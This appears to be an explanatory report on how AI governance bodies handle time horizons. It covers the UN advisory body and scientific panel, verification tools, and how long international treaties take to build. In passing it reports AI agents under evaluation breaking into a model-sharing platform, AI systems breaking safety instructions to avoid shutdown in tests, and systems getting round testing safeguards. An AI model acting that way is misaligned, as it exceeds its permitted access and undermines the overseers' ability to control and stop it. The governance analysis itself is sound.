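# Time horizons in global AI governance: acting now or designing institutions for the next twenty years

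## What a time horizon means in AI governance

International AI governance is the attempt by states, and by the organisations they share, to agree on rules for building and using artificial intelligence. Much of the groundwork falls to advisory bodies, groups of experts that a government or an international organisation asks for recommendations or assessments but that can't make decisions themselves. Such a body might have a year, one report and limited political attention. It could recommend something modest that governments could set up next year, such as a small office to coordinate existing work. Or it could draft a plan for an international AI agency, a proposed body with powers such as monitoring, verification and enforcement, whose main work might lie in the 2040s. The report could include both, but governments that consider it only once will probably take up just one of them.

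The example resembles a real case. The UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months from 26 October 2023 (United Nations, *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*). Its members recommended a small AI office in *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024) and declined, for the time being, to recommend an agency. Chesterman, who had been the body's principal researcher, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that governments in 2024 had neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious institutional design.

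Three other arrangements shape AI governance. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members assess the evidence but deliberately make no policy recommendations, as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports. All 193 UN member states discuss the subject in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The AI summits are a separate series with a new host government each time. They began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the fifth is scheduled for June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, 2026), a notice from the Swiss communications office.

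"Two decades" is a round figure, and fifteen or thirty years would do as well. It stands for the horizon of any institution whose founders expect it to outlast both the AI systems of their own day and the governments that signed its founding documents. Current arrangements have much shorter horizons. According to Tanner and colleagues, the scientific panel has a three-year remit and the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The summits have hosts through 2028, but Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) report in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the series still runs on informal structures and an ad hoc secretariat.

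### Risk horizon, lead time and design life

"An agency for the 2040s" can mean several things. If its proposers expect the harm to arrive in the 2040s, the phrase refers to the *risk horizon*, which is how far ahead a body looks when it lists harms and benefits. If they expect the harm sooner but think the agency will need until the 2040s to be ready, it refers to *lead time*, the years between proposing an institution and its being able to do its job. If they want an agency that opens in 2028 and is still useful in 2045, it refers to *design life*, the years for which an institution's designers intend it to remain useful.

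Risk horizon and lead time together determine the latest date to start building an institution, which is the year it is needed minus the years it takes to build. For example, if a harm is fifteen years away and the institution takes ten years to build, work must start within five years. If the harm is eight years away, work should have started two years ago, even though many people would still call the problem long-term. The year of need is uncertain, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers the US government a way to make decisions without settling it.

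Verification is one case where a distant risk can call for work now. If states one day agreed to limit the development of the most powerful AI models, each would want proof that the others were complying, and the tools for such proof need long preparation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests developing and piloting the tools first, then having world-class attackers try to break them, then manufacturing and adopting them. The task is harder than ordinary computer security because a government could have chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all colluding against the inspector. As of early 2025, most of the specific research problems were getting little or no work. Research on guarantees built into chips was a partial exception, having received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

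*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that work on verification tools should start now because they take a long time to develop, even though a treaty may be far off or may never come. Some steps have to be done in sequence, so a programme that begins only once the risks are acute, for instance after a catastrophe, may not have time to finish.

The opposite case is a harm that is already here but needs an institution with no end date. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) links chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. A government could respond with a single rule, but to learn whether it works, someone has to collect incident reports year after year, using the same definitions, as new systems come into use. The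 panel counts incident reporting among the forms of "continuous measurement" that AI needs, and compares it with established safety practice in other high-consequence industries. A register that closed after two years would be of little use, so the design life is long even though the risk horizon is zero.

The small office in the opening example could start next year and still be running in 2046, so its short lead time does not determine its design life. Large designs can begin with near-term steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which takes the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as models, explores four next steps towards a fuller system: an International AI Agency, national regulation, an agreement on AI chips and a US-led partnership. It points out that national regulation of nuclear power grew gradually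 over seventy years.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Most writing on AI sorts issues into "near-term" and "long-term" without separating these quantities, and the two terms can cover quite different periods. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which takes its periods from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defines the near term as roughly a year and the longer term as anything beyond three years. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) gives five to ten years as an example of the *medium* term.

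The trouble goes beyond dates. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who worked at Oxford and Cambridge, went through the definitions that other researchers had published and found four dimensions mixed together:

- Capabilities: whether an issue comes from today's AI systems or from much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the issue fairly well or can mostly speculate about it.
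- Extremity: whether to consider effects of every size or give priority to the very large ones.

These dimensions are all matters of degree, and only capabilities and impacts concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as people's reasons for working on one issue rather than another. A single author can switch between dimensions. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is much more advanced.

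Separating capabilities from impacts draws attention to a neglected group of issues, the lasting effects of systems that already exist. Unjust decisions by current algorithms might irreversibly worsen inequality. Applications that rely on large amounts of data might permanently change what people expect of privacy. An advisory body that considered only "near-term AI", and took that to mean short-lived effects, would miss both problems.

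The mixture also leads people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable work on the risk was at the time. Etzioni's survey gives evidence about when the risk will arrive, but little about how long it takes to prepare.

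Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme needs some adapting to fit institutions, because they wrote for researchers choosing topics and their dimensions describe issues. Capabilities and impacts cover the risk horizon reasonably well, but lead time and design life are properties of an institution and have to be added. Labels that depend on capability also go out of date quickly. In 2020, the danger of AI escaping human control was a standard "long-term" topic. By July 2026, the United Nations panel was describing laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

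### The Collingridge dilemma

Even when the time horizon is clear, it is hard to decide when to act. The best-known explanation comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. In the central passage, quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he argues that people can still control a technology in its early stages, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

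*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains the mechanism. A young technology keeps changing, and its effects show only after firms have built it into products and sold it widely, and people have adjusted their behaviour to it. By then many of those firms and people have an interest in keeping it, so the wide use that reveals its effects also creates resistance to controlling it. Chesterman gives one example of acting too early and one of acting too late. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and governments failed to act on social media for two decades before they began to struggle with its harms.

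Some technologies have been controlled effectively, which Collingridge's dilemma, taken strictly, would make impossible. Collingridge considered nuclear power the strongest example of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* nonetheless counts it, with civil aviation, among the successes of the past forty years, partly because engineers could build in several layers of protection and partly because technically competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities. Control has also worked well where the technology was new but the harm was familiar, as with air pollutants from combustion. It has worked less well where the risk depends on how people respond to an innovation, and where the capabilities are diffuse, expansive and hard to define.

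AI seems to fall mostly, though not entirely, on the bad side of that line. A handful of firms train the leading models, so regulators have only a few places to watch, somewhat as with reactors. But the United Nations panel also points out that once a developer releases an open model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, nobody can withdraw it.

Collingridge advised making decisions that people could correct afterwards. Genus and Stirling return to other remedies of his that later writers have undervalued, including keeping several options open, tolerating error without great loss of performance, and preventing entrenchment. This advice is more specific than the plea for early action that readers can easily take from the dilemma. Applied to institutions, it concerns how long they are designed to last at least as much as when they start, because starting early is less risky if the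 founders can still change what they have built.

### The evidence dilemma

In its July 2026 report, the UN scientific panel highlights a related problem that it calls an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions about AI, but evidence lags behind the pace of development and may arrive too late. They can act now on insufficient science, or wait and perhaps lose the chance to intervene.

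In Collingridge's dilemma, experience of a technology brings knowledge, but too late. The delay the United Nations panel describes arises because the means of measurement are falling behind. The companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. A model may also have memorised the answers, or may behave differently when it recognises a test. Meanwhile, one study the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would increase three- to eightfold between annual reports.

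The panel still judged the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It pointed to testing systems in changing, realistic environments, examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring systems after their release. Its confidence rests mostly on work that has yet to be done. The panel itself acknowledged that few actors have invested enough in measurement and that no common standard exists for analysing how people use AI while protecting their privacy.

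Each remedy also needs people and organisations to carry it out, and the United Nations panel calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic". Evidence therefore takes time to build up, just as an agency takes time to set up. If governments want to decide in the 2030s whether a large agency is worth having, they will need much of their evidence from independent evaluators and incident registers that have already been running for years.

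## How UN advisory bodies have set their horizon

The United Nations has set up two expert groups on AI since 2023, and they have treated time horizons very differently. The High-level Advisory Body on AI could propose institutions of any size but settled on measures that governments might start within a year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can describe risks however far in the future, but it must leave governments to decide how to respond.

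### A mandate that mentioned an agency

The Secretary-General proposed the advisory body in 2020, in a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, but formed it only in October 2023. Its 38 members came from governments, companies, civil society and universities, and served in a personal capacity. Its terms of reference, reprinted with the final report, gave it one year, a term the Secretary-General could extend. It had to deliver a first report, on the options for governing AI internationally, by 31 December 2023, and a second by 31 August 2024. The second report could include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency.

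The mandate included the long horizon from the start, but only as an option. Other clauses made smaller proposals more likely. Members had to avoid duplicating existing forums, make use of existing platforms, and respect both current UN structures and the "prerogatives" of nations, regions and industry. A small, donor-funded secretariat supported them. They had only eight months between the two deadlines and spent much of that time on consultation, which left little time to design an agency with a legal form, budget and powers that governments would accept.

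In the interim report that the United Nations published in December 2023, the advisory body's members interpreted their mandate broadly, to include both governing today's AI and preparing institutions for a world in which change keeps speeding up. Because those institutions would have to keep working as the world changed, the members concluded that AI governance should be agile, networked and flexible.

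That conclusion leaves open how large an institution should be. An agency with a broad charter and the power to revise its own rules could be flexible, while a very light network might lack the staff to respond to anything new. By the final report, though, the members were using "light" and "agile" almost as a pair.

### Why the final report stopped short

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills and capacity, a global fund, a framework for training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of these would have the power to inspect companies or enforce rules. The body wrote that it had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, and that it had considered an international AI agency but did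 not "currently" recommend one.

One of their reasons was that member states had shown little interest, during consultations, in an expensive new organisation. They also thought nobody had yet made the case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce. Finally, they limited themselves to what the United Nations, given its shortcomings, could realistically achieve within a year. An office inside the Secretariat could use funding and administrative procedures that governments had already negotiated.

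The political judgement drew on consultations with more than 2,000 participants in over 50 sessions, according to the United Nations catalogue entry for the report. Chesterman's later recollection of governments' mood is consistent with that judgement. It was probably right about 2024, but it is a much weaker guide to what governments would accept after a serious incident or what they would need in the 2040s.

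The remark that nobody had made the case is harder to accept from this body, because its terms of reference had invited it to do so. Its agenda also left little room for this. Its 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts covered subjects including education, children, agriculture, faith, health, standards, and peace and security, but judging by their titles, none dealt with how to design an agency or keep control of advanced systems.

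The members did give several pages to the models an agency might follow. They explained why the nuclear comparison goes only so far: nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, many of them in state hands, whereas the most powerful AI capabilities are spread across industry and states. They pointed to bodies that work without a treaty, such as the Financial Action Task Force, whose recommendations on money laundering carry weight because ignoring them damages a country's reputation. They also listed what an AI agency might do:

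- set safety standards;
- monitor systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights;
- investigate reports of incidents and misuse;
- verify that states were keeping their obligations;
- coordinate emergency responses and remedies for harm;
- promote cooperation on peaceful uses.

This covers the "functions" in the terms of reference. The members left the form open and gave no timeline.

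The one-year test did the most to shape the result. It rules out every institution that takes more than a year to build, however valuable it might be and however soon the world might need it. The members seem to have recognised this difficulty. Near the end, they admitted that they had hesitated between what was feasible and "lofty ambition", and had resolved to do both through a comprehensive vision that governments could carry out step by step. Their closing pages look five years ahead, to a technology landscape that "could appear drastically different". The report expressed a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. That rule helps a large group finish on time, but it probably also favours the proposals that divide the members least.

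### A warning and three thresholds

The members gave the best argument against their own restraint when they wrote that, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, "waiting for a threat to emerge" may mean that any response comes too late. The scientific panel named this problem the evidence dilemma two years later. The members accepted that their calculations would change if the risks became more acute, and they cited the control of chemical weapons as a precedent for institutions that grow with a danger. That precedent spans 94 years, from the Hague Conventions of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

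They then suggested some thresholds at which governments might reconsider an agency:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state;
- signs that AI systems have qualities suggesting "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024.

None of these conditions comes with a way to measure it. A "prospect" of uncontrollable systems is especially loose. Some researchers would have said it was met in 2024, while others would want to see people lose control of a system first. The point about traceability is more concrete, since an investigator could at least try to establish who was running a given system.

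The members were also vague about who would judge whether a threshold had been crossed. They thought a "watching brief" by distinguished experts would be a reasonable first step, and suggested that the proposed scientific panel commission research on the question for its quarterly digests. The panel would inform the policy dialogue, which could also become a place for governments to share information about incidents. Member states would decide whether to start a formal process. Nobody would have a duty to announce that a threshold had been crossed, and governments would have no duty to meet if somebody did. The plan would need both duties to contain a trigger in the strict sense, which is a condition agreed in advance that starts a stated action when it is met.

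### The 18-month survey

The advisory body also had its own evidence about risk from the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, a survey that the UN technology envoy's office ran for it from 13 to 25 May 2024. Responses came from 348 experts in 68 countries. The sample was drawn from the networks of the envoy's office and the advisory body, with extra invitations to under-represented regions, so the results reflect the views of a broad circle of consulted experts, not a random sample of the field. Half the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, and 127 had technical experience of training or developing AI.

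The survey asked respondents about the next 18 months. Over that period, 74% expected technical change to speed up and 89% expected adoption to do so. Some 71% were concerned or very concerned that AI would cause substantially more serious or widespread damage. The survey then asked about 14 kinds of harm separately. The most common concern was damage to the integrity of information, with 78% concerned or very concerned, followed by states' use of AI in armed conflict (75%) and inequality from concentrated control of the technology (74%). Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems (42%) and unintended interactions among AI systems (38%) ranked lowest.

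In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) put the number of agents at 1,200. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the agents' behaviour in August.

The break-in belongs to both of the categories that the experts ranked lowest, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Their 18-month period ended in November 2025, about eight months before the break-in, and they rated their concern without estimating probabilities. Among respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six did mention agentic systems, meaning AI that acts on its own towards a goal, as likely to have some of the most surprising or significant effects by 2025. Experts from outside the Western group were also more worried about autonomous actions, averaging 3.28 on a five-point scale against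 2.95. One break-in also doesn't show that disinformation or military use deserved less attention.

An 18-month ranking is a weak basis for deciding what to build, because an institution that needs two years to open will open after the period the ranking covers. The ranking is also likely to go out of date quickly. At the doubling rate the scientific panel cites, the length of software task that AI can complete would have grown 6- to 23-fold during the survey's 18 months.

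The advisory body looked further ahead when it asked about benefits. In August 2024 the envoy's office ran a companion survey on opportunities, in which 121 experts estimated how much progress they expected over the next three years and the date by which they thought a major impact was as likely as not. A three-year question about risks in May 2024 would have covered July 2026. It is impossible to know whether the experts would then have ranked autonomous action any higher, but the members would have had an answer about the period in which a new institution might be working.

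### What became of the seven recommendations

Governments moved quickly at first. In September 2024, the month of the final report, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, at the UN Summit of the Future. In it they agreed to create the scientific panel and the dialogue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

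The details of the panel and dialogue took much longer to settle, with consultations beginning on 17 January 2025, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Member states received a first full draft in March and had reached their fifth reading by 12 May. The UN General Assembly's record shows that it adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's members were selected in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. The panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its next annual report should inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page.

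The advisory body aimed for what was achievable within a year. Its two most successful proposals took longer, with the panel first meeting after about 18 months and the dialogue after almost 22. Most of that time went to negotiating terms and choosing people. Once the panel existed, it produced a report in four months.

The seven recommendations had fared as follows by the autumn of 2026:

| Recommendation | Outcome |
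|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted. Governments replaced quarterly digests with briefs at the panel's discretion, and ruled out policy prescriptions. |
| Policy dialogue | Adopted, with roughly yearly meetings where the advisory body had wanted two a year. |
| Standards exchange | Changed. In the Compact, governments called on standards bodies to work together. Resolution 79/325 created no exchange. |
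| Capacity development network | Changed. In the Compact, governments promised partnerships on AI skills and resources. |
| Global fund for AI | Not yet in being. The scientific panel still described it as a proposal in July 2026. |
| AI data framework | Changed. Governments asked a UN commission to set up a working group on data governance. |
| AI office | Changed. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose subject is wider than AI, coordinates support for the panel. |

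Governments most readily accepted the two proposals that commit them only to reading and talking. The proposals that needed money or shared resources became requests, promises or working groups. This partly supports the members' judgement of what governments would accept, because governments that would not pay for a modest fund were unlikely to pay for an inspectorate.

The dialogue's reduced schedule has already delayed discussion of METR's findings. The advisory body wanted governments to use the dialogue to share information about serious AI incidents, but the Geneva meeting came too early to discuss the findings, and the next one is ten months later. With two meetings a year, governments could have discussed them around the turn of the year.

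### Briefs and annual reports

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325, 2025) requires the panel to publish one summary report a year and lets it add thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. The annual report covers the whole field, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety, while each brief covers a single subject. The panel also updates governments on its work up to twice a year.

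In its preliminary report, the United Nations panel named possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and AI in courts and financial markets. Its first brief instead assessed the Hugging Face break-in and the wider research on losing control of AI agents. The panel published it on 21 September 2026, about four weeks after METR's investigation, as an advance unedited version so that world leaders would have it during the General Assembly's high-level week. If the panel could publish only an annual report, governments would have had to wait until 2027 for the assessment.

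The panel's speed depends on its independence. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release for the brief, explains that staff from the UN digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO support the panel but don't direct its scientific work. The panel's findings need no UN review or approval. The brief could not have appeared within weeks if 193 governments had needed to approve it line by line.

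The quality of a brief depends on existing research, however, because the panel synthesises evidence and has no power to collect any from companies. The investigation of the break-in was narrow. OpenAI had engaged METR, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR made clear that its review would be brief and would answer a specific set of questions rather than fully investigate the causes.

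The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI, so the panel cannot address states' use of AI in armed conflict. That was the second most widespread concern in the advisory body's 2024 survey, shared by three-quarters of the experts consulted.

The resolution leaves the panel some freedom over how far ahead it looks. The panel describes its purpose as giving governments the evidence they need to act "over the coming months and years". Its preliminary report sketches a longer path, from today's reasoning models through networks of agents to self-improving systems, but gives no dates for it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, distinguished in September between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", The Straits Times reported. Experts disagree mostly about the extrapolation, so a group of 40 that works by broad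 consensus will find it easier to write about what it knows, which is mostly recent.

### One report cycle or two

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper by researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed two separate reports. The United Nations would produce a broad report on a cycle of several years, with member states closely involved, somewhat like the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Independent scientists would write the other report every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Involving governments makes them more likely to accept the findings, but the process is too slow to keep up with advanced AI.

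The UN panel's yearly report had a forerunner in the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit and which Bengio also chairs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) was planned from February to July 2025 and published in February 2026, so even a report on a single subject takes about a year to produce. Countries nominate experts to advise its writers. Like the UN panel, the report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

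The United Nations has adopted the broad scope of the Carnegie and Oxford plan but not its slow cycle. Its panel reports every year and doesn't need government approval, so it is more like the independent report than the intergovernmental one. The panel's report also overlaps with the other annual publication, the Safety Report, which the panel cites repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma.

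Annual reporting suits a subject like AI capabilities, where a report on a five-year cycle would be out of date on publication. It is less suited to questions that take years of observation. The panel's list of gaps in the evidence includes several of these, such as AI's effects on labour markets, its cumulative effects on societies, and whether governance instruments work in practice. The panel could address them in a series of linked briefs, but its members would have to serve long enough to finish the series, and the panel's current remit is three years.

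### What a non-prescriptive panel leaves undone

Governments describe the panel's reports as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the panel may say what AI can do, what harm it causes and how well a safeguard works, but not which safeguard governments should adopt. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains the reasoning behind such arrangements in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and that institutions lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

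In practice, the preliminary report does make some recommendations, though only general ones. It describes agentic AI as a change that "demands action", argues that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and calls a UN platform for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". It does not specify which institution should do the work, with what powers, at what cost or by when, and a government would need these details to act. The advisory body was supposed to answer such questions, but its mandate ended with its report. The dialogue brings governments together, but its format of two days of statements from 193 states is not suited to drafting a plan.

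The panel could still do more under this rule than it has so far. A scientific body can describe the consequences of different choices without favouring any of them. For example, it could estimate how many inspectors a verification system would need, or how long training them would take, and leave governments to decide whether to create the system. The planned brief on governance instruments would be a natural place for this analysis, and the panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states.

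The same gap affects the advisory body's thresholds. In its September brief, the panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It found that halting the July incident gave no assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control today. This is close to the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable" systems that the advisory body had named as a reason to reconsider an agency. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But it did not predict a severe loss of control, and it had no mandate to declare that a threshold had been reached or to ask governments to meet.

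On the day the brief appeared, Finland and Norway led a declaration alongside the General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which opens by referring to capable AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards. The declaration calls on states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The Secretary-General drew attention to this call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. In 2026, former participants in the advisory body's work also called for an agency.

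The appetite that the advisory body found missing in 2024 had therefore begun to appear within two years, but not in the countries where it would matter most. According to news reports, 21 or 22 countries backed the declaration, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China was among them. By the scientific panel's figures, those two countries hold 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, so the declaration's supporters together hold at most 10%.

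## How long international institutions take to build

The declaration that Finland and Norway led in September 2026 asked states to explore an international institution for AI, which is a very early step. Lead time has about seven stages. Each has its own usual causes of delay:

- Recognition of the problem. Governments wait for evidence, or disagree about what the evidence means.
- A mandate to negotiate. Somebody has to convene the talks and settle what they cover. A powerful state that expects to lose from an agreement can stop it here.
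- Negotiation. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exact rules are rarely the obstacle, and that talks produce strong treaties when countries largely share clear goals.
- Signature. This is usually quick once a text exists, because signing costs a government little.
- Entry into force. Ministries and parliaments have to approve the treaty at home, and it binds nobody until a minimum number of states have ratified it.
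- Staff and budget. The institution needs a host country, regular contributions and specialists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent some twenty years in a "temporary" headquarters in a Vienna hotel, according to Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997).
- Working verification. Inspectors need tested tools, agreed procedures and a legal right of entry, which can mean a separate agreement with every state.

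The table shows how long these stages took for several well-known agreements, rounded to the nearest half-year. "Checks" covers both inspections and formal reviews of what states report.

| Case | Before formal talks | Talks to agreed text | Text to entry into force | Entry into force to working checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (first proposals 1946, agency 1957) | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 (first inspection, 1962) |
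| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | counted with the talks | 10 | 1.5 | 1 (first safeguards agreement, 1971) |
| Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections (1997) | 2 | 4 | differs by country | differs by country |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993, after bans on use in 1899 and 1925) | 43 or 55 since 1925 | 24 or 12 | 4.5 | under 1 |
| Climate convention (1992, after the scientific panel of 1988) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | none, states report on themselves |
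| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 19 since 1992 | 4 | 1 | 8 (first reports under common rules due, 2024) |
| Ozone convention (1985) | 7 | 4 | 3.5 | none |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 (procedure for non-compliance, 1990) |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | 3 | 2 | 2.5 so far | not begun |

In seven of the nine cases, governments agreed on a text within four years of starting negotiations. The exceptions were the two treaties that required states to give up weapons or barred them from acquiring any. Much of the time it took to build these institutions passed before negotiations began or after they ended, so anyone who looks only at negotiations will underestimate how long the process takes.

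### Nuclear and chemical inspections

The IAEA carried out its first inspection five years after it was founded. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to manage every plant able to produce nuclear weapons. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the Soviet Union vetoed the plan because it would have left the Americans with a monopoly on the bomb. President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in December 1953. States approved its statute in October 1956, and 26 had ratified it by the following July, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017).

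The agency then had trouble finding work. Fischer, who had helped to negotiate the statute, describes how its head, Sterling Cole, fought for a role in Western Europe. This was the main region outside North America and the Soviet Union with plans for large-scale nuclear power. The US government gave the role to Euratom, the European atomic energy community, largely because it wanted a strong and united Western Europe during the Cold War. Euratom also had a working safeguards system in 1958, when the agency had none. The decision kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. The agency's first inspection took place in Norway in 1962, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

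For decades afterwards, inspectors concentrated on the material that states declared. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 exposed the weakness of this approach, since Iraq had a full safeguards agreement. The agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which allowed more intrusive inspections, six years later, according to the IAEA's *Decisive Years*. So it took about nine years to build an agency for checking what states declared, and more than forty to build one for finding what they hid. An AI agency would probably need to look for hidden activity from the start, because governments that agreed to limit AI training would worry most about training in secret.

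Estimates for chemical weapons also depend on what one counts. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counts 12 years of negotiation, while Reaching Critical Will's *Chemical weapons* counts 24. The UN advisory body's precedent of 94 years starts with the Hague declaration of 1899. The first large-scale gas attack of the First World War, in 1915, got round that declaration by releasing gas from cylinders, which it didn't cover, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*. Neither the 1899 declaration nor the Geneva Protocol of 1925 created an inspectorate, so most of the 94 years passed without anyone building one.

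States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. In between, a Preparatory Commission worked out detailed procedures, so inspections could start within months of entry into force. Because this work took place during the wait for ratifications, the wait caused less delay than it appears to in the table. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar advantage, since the agency that would carry out its inspections was already eleven years old.

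### The Council of Europe's AI convention

There is already one binding treaty specifically on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Ten parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed it on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024.

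By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, which the EU had deposited that May. According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states, followed by a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027. No EU country has signed separately, so the three member states will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU member states that have signed, such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

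The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives two explanations in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) for why governments sign the convention without ratifying it. Ratifying takes domestic work, including legal reviews and sometimes new legislation. It would also set up a conference of the parties to interpret the convention and monitor how states carry it out. A government that has only signed can already present itself as a supporter of human rights in AI. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. Signing does legally oblige states to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

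The political explanation seems stronger. The IAEA's statute gathered 26 ratifications in nine months, while the AI convention gathered one in its first twenty months. Another Council of Europe treaty, which will set up a commission to decide claims for war damage in Ukraine, had been ratified by nine states and the EU by mid-September 2026, according to Европейская правда's *Нидерланды ратифицировали конвенцию о компенсационной комиссии для Украины* (2026). It needs 25 ratifications to enter into force, so it isn't in force either, but governments can clearly ratify faster when they want the institution.

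The AI convention also requires much less of states than an international AI agency would. It has no inspectors, and it leaves governments considerable freedom in how they apply it to companies. If states hesitate over the convention, they are likely to hesitate longer over inspections, unless they come to want inspections far more.

### Guest's forecast for an AI agreement

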